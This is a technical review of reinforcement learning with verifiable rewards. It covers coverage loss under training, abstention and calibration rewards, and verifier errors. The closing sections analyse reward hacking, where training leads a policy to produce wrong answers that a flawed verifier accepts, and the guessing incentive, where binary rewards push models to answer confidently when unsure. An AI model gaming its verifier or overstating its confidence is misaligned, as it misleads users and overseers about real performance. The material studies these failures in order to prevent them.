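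Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 mathematics problems and allowed up to 1,024 attempts at each test problem. Training usually raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a puzzle that Qwen rarely solved before training, Qwen's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. On AIME 2025, coverage rose for one model and fell for the other. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training reversed the direction in which its coverage changed on CodeContests. These mixed results are consistent with the theory that coverage depends on how well the favoured strategies match the test.

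The team also used a language model to sort Qwen's solutions to 240 questions by strategy, with 16 responses per question before training and 16 after. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that did not appear in any of the 16 base responses. These strategies may not be new, because one that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of being missing from 16 responses.

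Coverage can also fall in supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) trace this to forks in the training data, where several continuations look equally reasonable and the example follows one without explaining why. They fine-tuned small models to write out the path from a start node to a target in a branching graph. Pass@1 rose throughout training, while pass@k at large k rose and then fell. The models became very confident in one branch at the fork, whether it was right or wrong. When the examples ran backwards from the target, there was no choice to make, and pass@k stayed near 100%. They report the same contrast under RLVR.

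In another experiment, models were fine-tuned on school mathematics problems, with half of the solutions in words and half in Python code. Coverage held up well when each problem came with both kinds of solution, but fell sharply at large k when each came with only one, because the models learned to use only one kind of solution for each question. Varying the first tokens of the response recovered part of the lost coverage without retraining, so the models could still produce at least some of the missing solutions.

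Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested whether a model can gain accuracy without committing so strongly to one way of working. They ran a base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, alongside its GRPO-trained version. Wherever the two disagreed about the most likely next token, the combined system used the trained model's choice, and everywhere else it sampled from the base model. They disagreed at about 4% of positions. The results on 120 AIME problems, in per cent, were:

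| System | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3 | 31.0 | 61.6 |
| Trained model | 19.8 | 39.4 | 61.4 |
| Combination | 19.0 | 41.7 | 67.5 |

The combination kept nearly all of the accuracy gain and solved more problems than the trained model at 256 attempts. Its lead over the base model is less certain, since the 95% confidence interval just includes zero. Picking one of the two models at random for each whole response, in proportions that gave the same pass@1, reached only 61.5% at k = 256. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that lost diversity causes the lower coverage, but their result suggests that a model can keep most of the accuracy gain while losing less variety. The combination runs both models at every token, so it is a diagnostic rather than a practical way to generate text.

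### Training for too long

Part of the loss of coverage comes late in training, when there is little accuracy left to gain. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs on the MATH training set. Between the 5th epoch and the 20th, average pass@1 on two other benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

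In their explanation, pass@k gives a problem very little weight unless its pass rate is very low. One correct response in a group of eight suggests a pass rate of about 1/8, and at that rate pass@256 is already practically 1. More training on the problem can barely raise coverage, but it continues to concentrate the policy on the solutions it already produces most often.

To test this, Yuan and colleagues updated the model only on problems where a particular number of its eight responses were correct. Updating only on problems with no correct responses raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. GRPO would learn nothing from such groups, so the team gave wrong responses a reward of −1, and the policy learned only from its failures. Zhu and colleagues had already found that learning from failures preserves coverage, so the experiment does not separate the effect of choosing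 these problems from the effect of learning only from failures.

The team also tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems became unsolvable, so pass@256 fell overall.

### Lucky hits

At large k, a model can also get credit for a guess. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A model that guessed uniformly would solve 23% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts and 64% in 1,024. If it could narrow each answer down to 100 candidates, it would solve 92% in 256 attempts. Base models may benefit more from guessing because their answers vary more. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the base model gave an average of 9.4 different final answers in 16 responses, and the trained model gave 8.0.

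Wen, Liu and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore propose a stricter measure called CoT-pass@k (CoT stands for chain of thought). It uses the same formula as pass@k but counts a response as correct only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by DAPO. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the base model caught up under ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead under CoT-pass@k up to k = 1,024. The two models differed little on easier benchmarks, and training brought no improvement on Minerva.

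Their explanation of the improvement resembles Barzilai and colleagues' analysis of single steps. GRPO favours correct reasoning on average as long as correct reasoning reaches the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does, but a flawed response that happens to reach the right answer is still rewarded. In their training run, the policy learned to answer most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial share of those responses still contained flawed reasoning.

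The measure depends on its judge, an eight-billion-parameter language model that checked each response several times. Wen and colleagues inspected some of its verdicts by hand and got similar results whether they required one, most or all of a response's verdicts to be favourable. The judge could still have the same bias in every check, for instance by marking down a base model's brief solutions as incomplete.

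Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind rare successes by hand. Of 25 very hard school mathematics problems that the base model solved, 24 had at least one response with sound reasoning, as did 5 of 6 on AIME 2024. The same crossover appeared on programming problems, where a lucky guess is unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests. Lucky guesses probably inflate base models' AIME scores, but they do not explain the whole pattern.

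### Where the dispute stands

Other work reports that RLVR can widen coverage. Cheng and colleagues cite *ProRL*, a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues that found broader coverage after prolonged training. Wen and colleagues note that *ProRL* also reported some loss of pass@k. They cite the report on another model, AceReason-Nemotron, for significant gains up to k = 1,024. The choice of objective also matters, since models trained with MaxRL beat their base models at large k in most comparisons.

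The crossover that Yue and colleagues described is real and common, particularly in mathematics with GRPO and small groups. Their broader claim, that the base model limits what RLVR can achieve, has much weaker support. Group size, training data, the length of the run and the base model can each change the direction of the effect. Sampling also cannot show that a solution was absent from the base model, because a response with a probability of one in a million will almost never appear in 1,024 attempts.

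Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the base model can already do. If the model sometimes produces full solutions, training mostly makes them more frequent. If it has the necessary skills but rarely combines them, training may teach it the combination. Qu cites 2025 experiments by Lifan Yuan and colleagues in which models that had learned two functions separately then learned, through reinforcement learning, to apply one to the result of the other. If the model lacks the skills, it needs other training first.

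Qu tested part of this on three small language models. Models that had mastered every individual skill could still fail to improve under reinforcement learning if none of their samples was a complete solution. After a modest amount of supervised training on combinations of skills, the models produced a few successes, and reinforcement learning then improved them substantially.

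## Why a right-or-wrong reward encourages guessing

Some questions require facts that a model never learned and can't work out by reasoning, such as the birthday of a little-known person. Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% to four possible answers. Suppose these probabilities are also accurate, so that over many such questions the first answer is correct 40% of the time.

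Suppose a model assigns well-calibrated probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to four possible answers. Under a binary reward, always giving the most likely answer earns 0.40 on average. Sampling answers in proportion to their probabilities earns 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30, and saying "I don't know" earns 0, the same as a wrong answer. The policy that maximizes reward therefore never abstains and always gives the most likely answer, which is wrong 60% of the time. Users who ask more than once get the same answer each time, so they can't detect the uncertainty that varied answers from sampling would reveal.

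If a group of eight responses contains one lucky guess and seven abstentions, a single GRPO update makes the guess more likely and abstaining less likely.

A right-or-wrong reward encourages the model to guess, but not to sound certain. A verifier that checks only the final answer gives a correct guess full marks even if the model says it is unsure. The reward also gives the model no incentive to state its confidence accurately.

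### How a penalty creates a threshold

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs c points. An answer that is correct with probability p then earns on average

p − c(1 − p) = (1 + c)p − c,

which is above zero only if p > c/(1 + c). A penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile above 50%, a penalty of 3 above 75% and a penalty of 9 above 90%. In the example, the first answer is worth giving only if c is less than 2/3. To set a threshold t, a developer chooses c = t/(1 − t). The binary reward is the case c = 0, where any chance of success justifies an answer.

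In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compare the two rewards directly. They trained the model Qwen3-14B on factual questions, once with a binary reward and once with a penalty that matched the threshold in the prompt. They then scored both versions with penalties for errors, on a scale where a perfect model would get 0.3. The version trained with penalties scored 0.17 higher on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA and 0.31 higher on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine.

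### The argument that tests teach models to guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses this incentive in a two-part explanation of hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models produce.

People's birthdays follow no pattern, so a language model can only memorise them, and many appear in the training text once or not at all. The share of facts that appear exactly once is a standard estimate of how often a new question will concern a fact missing from that text. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-calibrated base model has an error rate of at least roughly this share. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors.

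The second part explains why later training does not remove these errors. Developers choose models and methods by their benchmark scores, and nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. They propose adding the penalty to existing benchmarks and stating it in each question, so that a model can adjust to it. (Their preprint gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but the formula gives 3.)

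The later *Nature* version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), tested this proposal on four leading models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered 4,326 factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. A simple safeguard, in which the model answered twice and abstained if the answers disagreed, reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty, although the version used at a penalty of zero picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

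Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering. They were overconfident even when the prompt stated the penalty for an error. The experiment shows that scoring can change which method looks best, but it does not test how scoring affects training.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the incentive argument but says binary grading amplifies hallucination alongside other causes, such as preference tuning, which can reward confident answers whether or not they are correct. OpenAI's research summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, also says that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations.

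Researchers also disagree about whether one model can serve users with different thresholds. Kalai and colleagues suggested that a single model might be best at every threshold if the prompt states the threshold. Mohamadi and colleagues replied that a model of limited capacity cannot suit every attitude to risk. Wu and colleagues trained a model on randomly chosen thresholds and found that its behavior did not change with the threshold.

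### Training a model to abstain

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, attribute Wu and colleagues' failure to the way GRPO normalizes rewards. Suppose two of the eight responses in a group abstain and six are wrong. With a penalty of 1, the rewards are 0 and −1, and with a penalty of 9 they are 0 and −9. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58 in both cases. The size of the penalty affects the advantages only in groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

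RLEC subtracts the group average but does not divide by the standard deviation. Without that division, prompts with high thresholds would dominate the updates, since a threshold of 0.9 carries a penalty of 9. RLEC therefore multiplies all rewards at threshold t by (1 − t)^b and raises b from 0 to 1 during training. The factor is the same for every response to a prompt, so it does not affect whether answering is worthwhile, but it does affect learning. With b fixed at 1 from the start, the model never learned to tell the thresholds apart.

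He and colleagues used RLEC to train a four-billion-parameter model on 30,000 mathematics and reading questions. As the threshold in the prompt rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Changing the threshold hardly affected models trained with Wu and colleagues' method, a fixed penalty or a binary reward. When the RLEC model had to answer every question, its accuracy was 57.4%, compared with 58.2% for the model trained with a binary reward.

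One model can therefore learn to follow different thresholds, but 81% is below the requested 90%. The method also did badly on obscure facts. On a verified version of SimpleQA, a larger model trained with RLEC could answer only 8.3% of the questions correctly, yet it attempted so many that it scored lower on average than a model that always abstains.

Terven and colleagues compared this kind of training with leaving the model unchanged and training a selector to choose which of its answers to show. The selector is an adapted copy of the model that estimates whether an answer is correct. The table gives average scores at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. The reinforcement learning row is the best of four variants.

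| System | TriviaQA score | Questions answered | Errors among answers | NQ-Open score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | −0.1412 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.2786 |
| Reinforcement learning | +0.0091 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −0.0225 |
| Original model's own confidence, calibrated | +0.0242 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.0308 |
| Learned selector | +0.0425 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.0120 |
| Always abstaining | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

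Reinforcement learning stopped most of the guessing, but a filter that needs little compute and uses the original model's own confidence scored higher on TriviaQA. The comparison is uneven because the filter was trained on 2,000 questions and the reinforcement-learning model on 504. A penalty that depended on the stated threshold was not reliably better than a fixed one. On NQ-Open, which none of the systems had trained on, always abstaining scored higher than all of them.

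### Rewarding honest confidence

A model can also answer every question and state a confidence q, which each user compares with their own threshold. Training then has to reward the model for stating its confidence honestly. A scoring rule grades a stated probability against the outcome, and is proper if stating the true probability gives the best expected score. One example is the Brier score, (q − r)², where r is the binary reward and lower scores are better.

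Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add this score to the binary reward. Their method, RLCR, uses

reward = r − (q − r)².

A correct answer earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer is correct with probability p, the average reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)².

The second term is zero only when q = p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being correct, which earns p². Because p² rises with p, the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. In the opening example, the first answer earns 0.16 with a stated confidence of 0.4, and the second earns 0.09 with a stated confidence of 0.3. The first answer earns −0.20 if the model states complete confidence in it.

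RLCR is closely related to the penalty threshold. Suppose a user with threshold t accepts the answer only if q is at least t, and scores 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for none. This is the earlier penalty rule multiplied by 1 − t. Adding up the scores over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

∫₀^q (r − t) dt = qr − q²/2,

which is half the RLCR reward, because r² = r. He and colleagues use this identity to compare the two methods. RLCR in effect trains for every threshold at once, with equal weight on each.

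The reward also changes how much each problem counts. At a stated confidence q, a correct answer earns 2q more than a wrong one, a difference of 1.8 at a confidence of 0.9 but only 0.1 at 0.05. If the stated confidence equals the pass rate p, the transform is h(p) = p², with weight 2p. RLCR therefore gives more weight to problems the policy already solves, whereas maximum likelihood training gives more weight to hard ones.

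### Why log loss fails

Log loss is another proper scoring rule. Using it in place of the Brier score gives a reward of 1 + log q for a correct answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one. An honest model then earns on average

p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p).

At p = 0.5 this is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while an answer that is certainly wrong, stated with a confidence of 0, earns 0. The model therefore does better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence than by making an honest attempt, unless p is above about 0.65.

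Damani and colleagues prove that a proper scoring rule avoids this problem if the reward for correctness is at least as large as the most that being right can lower the score. For the Brier score, that reduction is at most 1, exactly what a correct answer earns. If the Brier penalty counted double, however, a rise in p would lower the reward whenever p was below 0.25. For log loss, the reduction grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no fixed reward for correctness removes the problem entirely. With a reward of 5 points for a correct answer, the perverse incentive remains only when p is below 0.007.

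Log loss is safe when the model cannot choose which answer to assign a probability to. *SanSi* (Gan, Lee and Kang, 2026) uses log loss and the Brier score together to train a model that gives a probability to every option in a fixed list. The model cannot deliberately answer with nonsense, because it must always put some probability on the correct option.

### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of them from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They also trained on mathematics problems with numerical answers. To measure calibration error, they sorted answers into ten bins by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy.

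| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on other tasks | Calibration error on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HotpotQA** | | | | |
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Binary reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| **Mathematics** | | | | |
| None (base model) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
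| Binary reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Binary reward, separate classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.33 |
| RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |
| RLCR after fine-tuning | 72.2% | 0.08 | 43.8% | 0.18 |

After binary training on HotpotQA, the calibration error was 0.37, equal to the error rate, as it would be if every answer were given 100% confidence. Binary training still reduced calibration error on the training task, because accuracy rose towards the model's inflated confidence. On other tasks, accuracy rose less and calibration got worse.

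RLCR almost eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA but reduced accuracy by 0.9 points. A model can have low calibration error without separating right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that was right 62% of the time and stated 62% confidence for every question would also be well calibrated on average. Its Brier score would be 0.24, compared with 0.21 for RLCR, so RLCR's stated confidence helps only moderately to separate right answers from wrong ones. On mathematics, a separate classifier trained to judge the answers did this better, but it requires running a second model.

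The variant in the last row of the table began with supervised fine-tuning on 500 examples in which DeepSeek-R1 discussed what might be wrong with each solution. It had the best calibration, but its accuracy on other tasks fell to 43.8%, below the base model's. Damani and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning made the model forget earlier skills, which would fit Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that supervised fine-tuning causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning.

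The reward improved calibration more than the instruction to reason about uncertainty did. With that instruction, the binary-trained model's calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without the instruction, and used fewer than half as many tokens.

### Confidence from agreement between answers

A model's stated confidence is sampled text, so it can vary between samples. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, found that a model trained with RLCR often reported different confidences for the same answer. Their method, CSR, samples several responses, groups those with the same meaning, and measures confidence by how concentrated the responses are in a few groups.

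Binary training can ruin this measure because the best policy repeats its first guess, so CSR adds a second term to the binary reward. Under this term, a correct response earns the share of the other responses in its group that agree with it, and a wrong one earns the share that disagree. If the two terms have equal weight, the best policy in the opening example gives the four answers 48%, 24%, 16% and 12% of the time, which is close to its beliefs. But once one answer has a probability above 50%, the best policy gives that answer every time, so agreement at the optimum is the same for a belief of 60% as for one of 99%.

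Yu and colleagues trained three models on HotpotQA and tested them on four sets of questions. For the Llama model, the average calibration error was 0.19 after binary training, 0.16 after RLCR and 0.11 after CSR. Its accuracy on HotpotQA fell in the same order, from 30.8% to 28.2% to 27.0%. CSR also had a lower average calibration error than RLCR for the other two models. A user has to sample several responses to get a confidence estimate from CSR, whereas RLCR provides one with a single response.

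### Giving several answers at once

If a user can consider more than one possibility, the model can list several answers instead of guessing one or abstaining. In the opening example, a response that lists the first three answers contains the correct one 90% of the time. Three independent samples from the model's beliefs would include it only 64% of the time, because they often repeat an answer.

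Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, train a model to write such a list of answers in one response. The reward is the number of correct answers in the list. In a second version, the model also states its confidence in each answer, and the average Brier score is subtracted from the reward. They compare these lists with repeated samples from a model trained to give one answer.

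On a medical dataset where several diagnoses can fit the symptoms, training without confidences raised the average number of correct diagnoses per set from 0.62 to 0.79, but the accuracy of the first diagnosis fell from 50% to 42%. This may be because a correct diagnosis earns the same reward wherever it appears in the list, so nothing encourages the model to put its best one first. On HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, the average number of correct answers per set rose from 0.17 to 0.27, and first-answer accuracy stayed at 19%.

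On short programming tasks, first-answer accuracy rose from 29% to 49%, and the whole set of programs took fewer than half as many tokens. This comparison overstates the gain from training, because the untrained model already reached 34% when the prompt asked for several programs. A binary reward gives every correct program the same score, but the list format required different programs, and the average number of distinct programs per set rose from 2.1 to 3.0.

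## What happens when the verifier makes mistakes

Training raises the probability that the verifier accepts a response. That probability equals the pass rate only if the verifier is exact. Real verifiers make two kinds of mistakes: false negatives, where they reject a correct response, and false positives, where they accept an incorrect one. The damage depends partly on how often these errors happen, but more on whether the policy can learn to cause them.

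### How often verifiers err

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors. Programs that compare a final answer with a key mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Unit tests mostly err by accepting wrong programs, and language models acting as judges also tend to err by accepting wrong answers. Each group has exceptions, because the direction of the errors depends on what the verifier checks and who built it.

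Answer checkers reject correct answers that come in an unexpected form, such as "180 minutes" instead of "3 hours". *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular checkers on problems from four mathematics training sets, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard. More than 99% of the answers that the checkers accepted were correct, but on average they accepted only 86% of the correct answers. They accepted 78% on the hardest set, and below 60% on general science questions. They also rejected more correct answers when a stronger model wrote them.

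In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) sampled four answers to each of about 250,000 mathematics problems. A rule-based checker rejected 226,000 properly formatted answers, and two language models agreed that 87,000 of these, or 38.5%, were correct. That figure is a share of the rejected answers, although the abstract presents it as a share of all responses. If the checker accepted most of the other answers, its false-negative rate was nearer 10%. The most common causes of the wrongful rejections were ordinary words in the answer, formatting, and notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality.

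A wrong program can pass its unit tests because they try only a few inputs. MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, has about three tests per task. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) sampled programs from an untrained model and found that 15.3% of those that passed these tests failed a much larger set. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled in the audit, repeated attempts produced a wrong fix that passed the tests. Even a proof checker verifies only a proof of the formal statement, which may not express the intended problem.

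Language models used as judges can accept responses that contain no answer. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, short, content-free text raised the average false-positive rate of a 70-billion-parameter judge to 81%, and larger judges did not reliably make fewer of these errors. A panel of judges helps less than its size suggests, because the judges tend to make the same mistakes. Another study estimated that nine leading judges provided the equivalent of about two independent votes.

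### Random errors

Suppose that the verifier's errors depend only on whether the response is correct. It accepts a correct response with probability TPR (the true-positive rate) and a wrong one with probability FPR (the false-positive rate). On a prompt with pass rate p, the expected observed reward is then

TPR · p + FPR · (1 − p) = FPR + D · p, where D = TPR − FPR.

The FPR term is constant, so the gradient of the observed reward is D · ∇p, where D is the verifier's net discrimination and p is the pass rate. If D is between 0 and 1, training still raises the pass rate, but more slowly than with a perfect verifier. If D is 0, the reward provides no training signal, and if D is negative, training lowers the pass rate.

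With a TPR of 0.9, an FPR of 0.1 and a pass rate of 0.25, the expected observed reward is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.30. The verifier accepts 30% of the responses, and three quarters of these are correct. The average gradient has the same direction as with an exact verifier and 80% of its size. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the size again, but not the direction.)

Gupta and Joshi report error rates that let us calculate D directly. The first two rows come from the same study of the MATH-500 benchmark, and the third comes from a separate test with artificially corrupted answers.

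| Verifier | False negatives | False positives | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 10.4% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Language model judge | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B reward model | 39.2% | 2.0% | 0.59 |

D describes only the average gradient, but a verifier's errors also add noise, most of all on hard problems. With the same TPR and FPR, the verifier accepts 10.8% of the responses to problem C, whose pass rate is 0.01, and only one in twelve of these is correct. If q is the share of responses that the verifier accepts and all scores have about the same length, the number of samples needed for a given relative precision is proportional to q(1 − q)/D². This is 1.75 times as many samples as with an exact verifier at a pass rate of 0.25, and 15 times as many for problem C.

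Random errors also change the optimum when there is a KL penalty. A correct response earns only D more than a wrong one on average, so the best policy multiplies the odds of being correct by e^(D/β) instead of e^(1/β). With a starting pass rate of 0.1 and β = 0.5, the optimal pass rate falls from 0.45 to 0.35 when D is 0.8, and longer training cannot close that gap. With the very small penalties that developers often use, the difference is negligible.

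### Experiments with random errors

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, tested the role of D on about 10,000 Python problems. They trained Qwen2.5-3B by GRPO with groups of eight and no KL penalty, and randomly flipped the unit tests' verdicts with chosen probabilities. They ran each setting five times, for two epochs each. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first try.

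| D | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Pass@1 after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |

The sign of D predicted the direction of learning in every case. Under the theory, any positive D also eventually leads to a pass rate of 1 if there is no KL penalty, so noise affects the speed of learning but not the final pass rate. Two epochs of training are too few to test this.

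At D = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this to their formulas for late training, but those formulas imply the opposite, since the share of wrong responses falls like 1/t² without false negatives but only like 1/t with them. Sampling noise is a more likely reason. At a pass rate of 0.13, the verifier that makes only false negatives accepts 4% of responses, and the one that makes only false positives accepts 74%. The average signal before normalisation is the same for both, but the variance of the reward is about five times as large with false positives. On problems with a pass rate above 0.5, false negatives should add more noise than false positives.

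Some models learn under far heavier noise. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which flipping the rewards for 40% of the questions reduced D to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without noise. When the rewards for 50% of the questions were flipped, which makes D 0, the model learned nothing.

Other results fit the theory less well. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped 30% of the rewards, although D was still 0.4. Plesner and colleagues found that flipping the rewards of up to 15% of whole groups lowered scores by less than two points, while flipping those of 10% of individual responses lowered them by three to five. In El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments, scores fell by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. They trained with a KL penalty, a fixed number of epochs and no clipping.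 A short test suggested that clipping would have recovered about six points.

Learning despite noise may also depend more on the model than on the reward. In one experiment, training with random rewards (D = 0) raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about whether Qwen's gain came from clipping, benchmark questions in its earlier training data, or its general strength. This matters for the whole subject because 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's review used a Qwen model.

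The false negatives of real answer checkers behave much like random ones. Early in one training run by Xu and colleagues, the checker marked every response wrong for 50% of the prompts, while language model annotators did so for only 35%. The difference consists of prompts that should have produced an update but did not. Xu and colleagues added a small model that rechecks each response the checker rejects, which raised average accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5% and made each training step 6% longer. Huang and colleagues gained 2.3 points with a similar method, which increased training time by 26%.

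### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows both error rates can remove the bias by replacing the observed reward r with (r − FPR)/D. In the example above, an accepted response then gets a reward of 1.125 and a rejected one gets −0.125. The average reward is 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1 for a correct response and 0.1 × 1.125 − 0.9 × 0.125 = 0 for a wrong one.

This correction helps less than it seems to, because once the trainer subtracts a baseline, the formula only divides every advantage by D. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes one such correction as effectively a change in the learning rate. Dividing by D restores the size of the average step but does not remove the noise, and it magnifies the noise when D is small. The correction can help more when error rates differ between kinds of problem, because one learning rate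 cannot compensate for all of them.

Cai and colleagues developed a correction for verifier errors that needs only the false-negative rate. It estimates this rate during training by having a small model check about 10% of the rejected responses. Gupta and Joshi report that when false negatives depended on the answer's format, this method scored 31.2, compared with 20.4 without correction. With real verifiers, the gain was only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

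Zhu and Kang replaced correct reference answers with wrong answers that the model tended to give. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when they replaced 10% of the reference answers and by 9.8 points when they replaced all of them. Cai and colleagues' correction did not help, even with the true error rates, because its formula assumes that every wrong response has the same chance of acceptance, while a verifier with a wrong answer key accepts one particular wrong answer every time. Rechecking the labels was the only remedy that worked.

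### When a policy can exploit an error

A policy can exploit the verifier's false positives if they depend on a feature that the policy can learn to produce. The objective does not discourage this, because a correct response and an accepted error both receive a reward of 1. If the reward rises while true performance falls, researchers call this reward hacking.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show how this can happen with just three possible outcomes. Let p_G be the probability of a correct response, p_H that of an accepted error and p_N that of a rejected response. In this example, p = p_G + p_H is the probability of acceptance, so the true pass rate is p_G. The policy has one adjustable number for each outcome and turns these numbers into probabilities by the softmax rule:

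p_G = e^(θ_G) / (e^(θ_G) + e^(θ_H) + e^(θ_N)), and likewise for the others.

Training follows the gradient of p. Differentiating gives

∂p/∂θ_G = p_G(1 − p_G) − p_G · p_H = p_G(1 − p), and ∂p/∂θ_H = p_H(1 − p).

The log-odds of an accepted error against a correct response are log(p_H/p_G) = θ_H − θ_G. During training they therefore change at the rate

(p_H − p_G)(1 − p).

If accepted errors start out more common than correct responses, their lead grows. Suppose that 10% of the responses are correct, 15% are accepted errors and the verifier rejects the rest. Along the path that training follows, e^(−θ_G) − e^(−θ_H) and the sum of the three numbers both stay constant, which is enough to calculate the later stages:

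| Accepted | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10% | 15% |
| 80% | 23% | 57% |
| 90% | 22% | 68% |
| 99% | 12% | 87% |

The observed reward rises throughout, while the true pass rate rises to about 23% and then falls towards zero. If the starting probabilities are swapped, correct responses come to dominate, making up 87% of the total when acceptance reaches 99%.

The best policy under a KL penalty keeps the starting proportions among accepted responses, so incorrect ones would stay 1.5 times as common as correct ones. Close to full acceptance, about 40% of the responses would be correct. Gradient ascent does not keep this ratio, because the more common outcome gets the larger update.

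A real network has shared parameters, so the starting probabilities do not settle the matter alone. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the average scores of the three kinds of response, and let q = p_H/p now be the share of errors among accepted responses. Moya and colleagues prove that this share grows exactly when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q · |s_H − s_G|² > 0.

The term with q is never negative, and arises because accepted errors contribute to the gradient in proportion to their share. The second term can have either sign. It is positive if changes that make correct responses more likely relative to rejected ones also tend to make accepted errors more likely relative to correct responses. This could happen when copying a hint is easier to learn than solving the problem. If this second term is negative enough, training favours correct responses even though the verifier accepts the errors.

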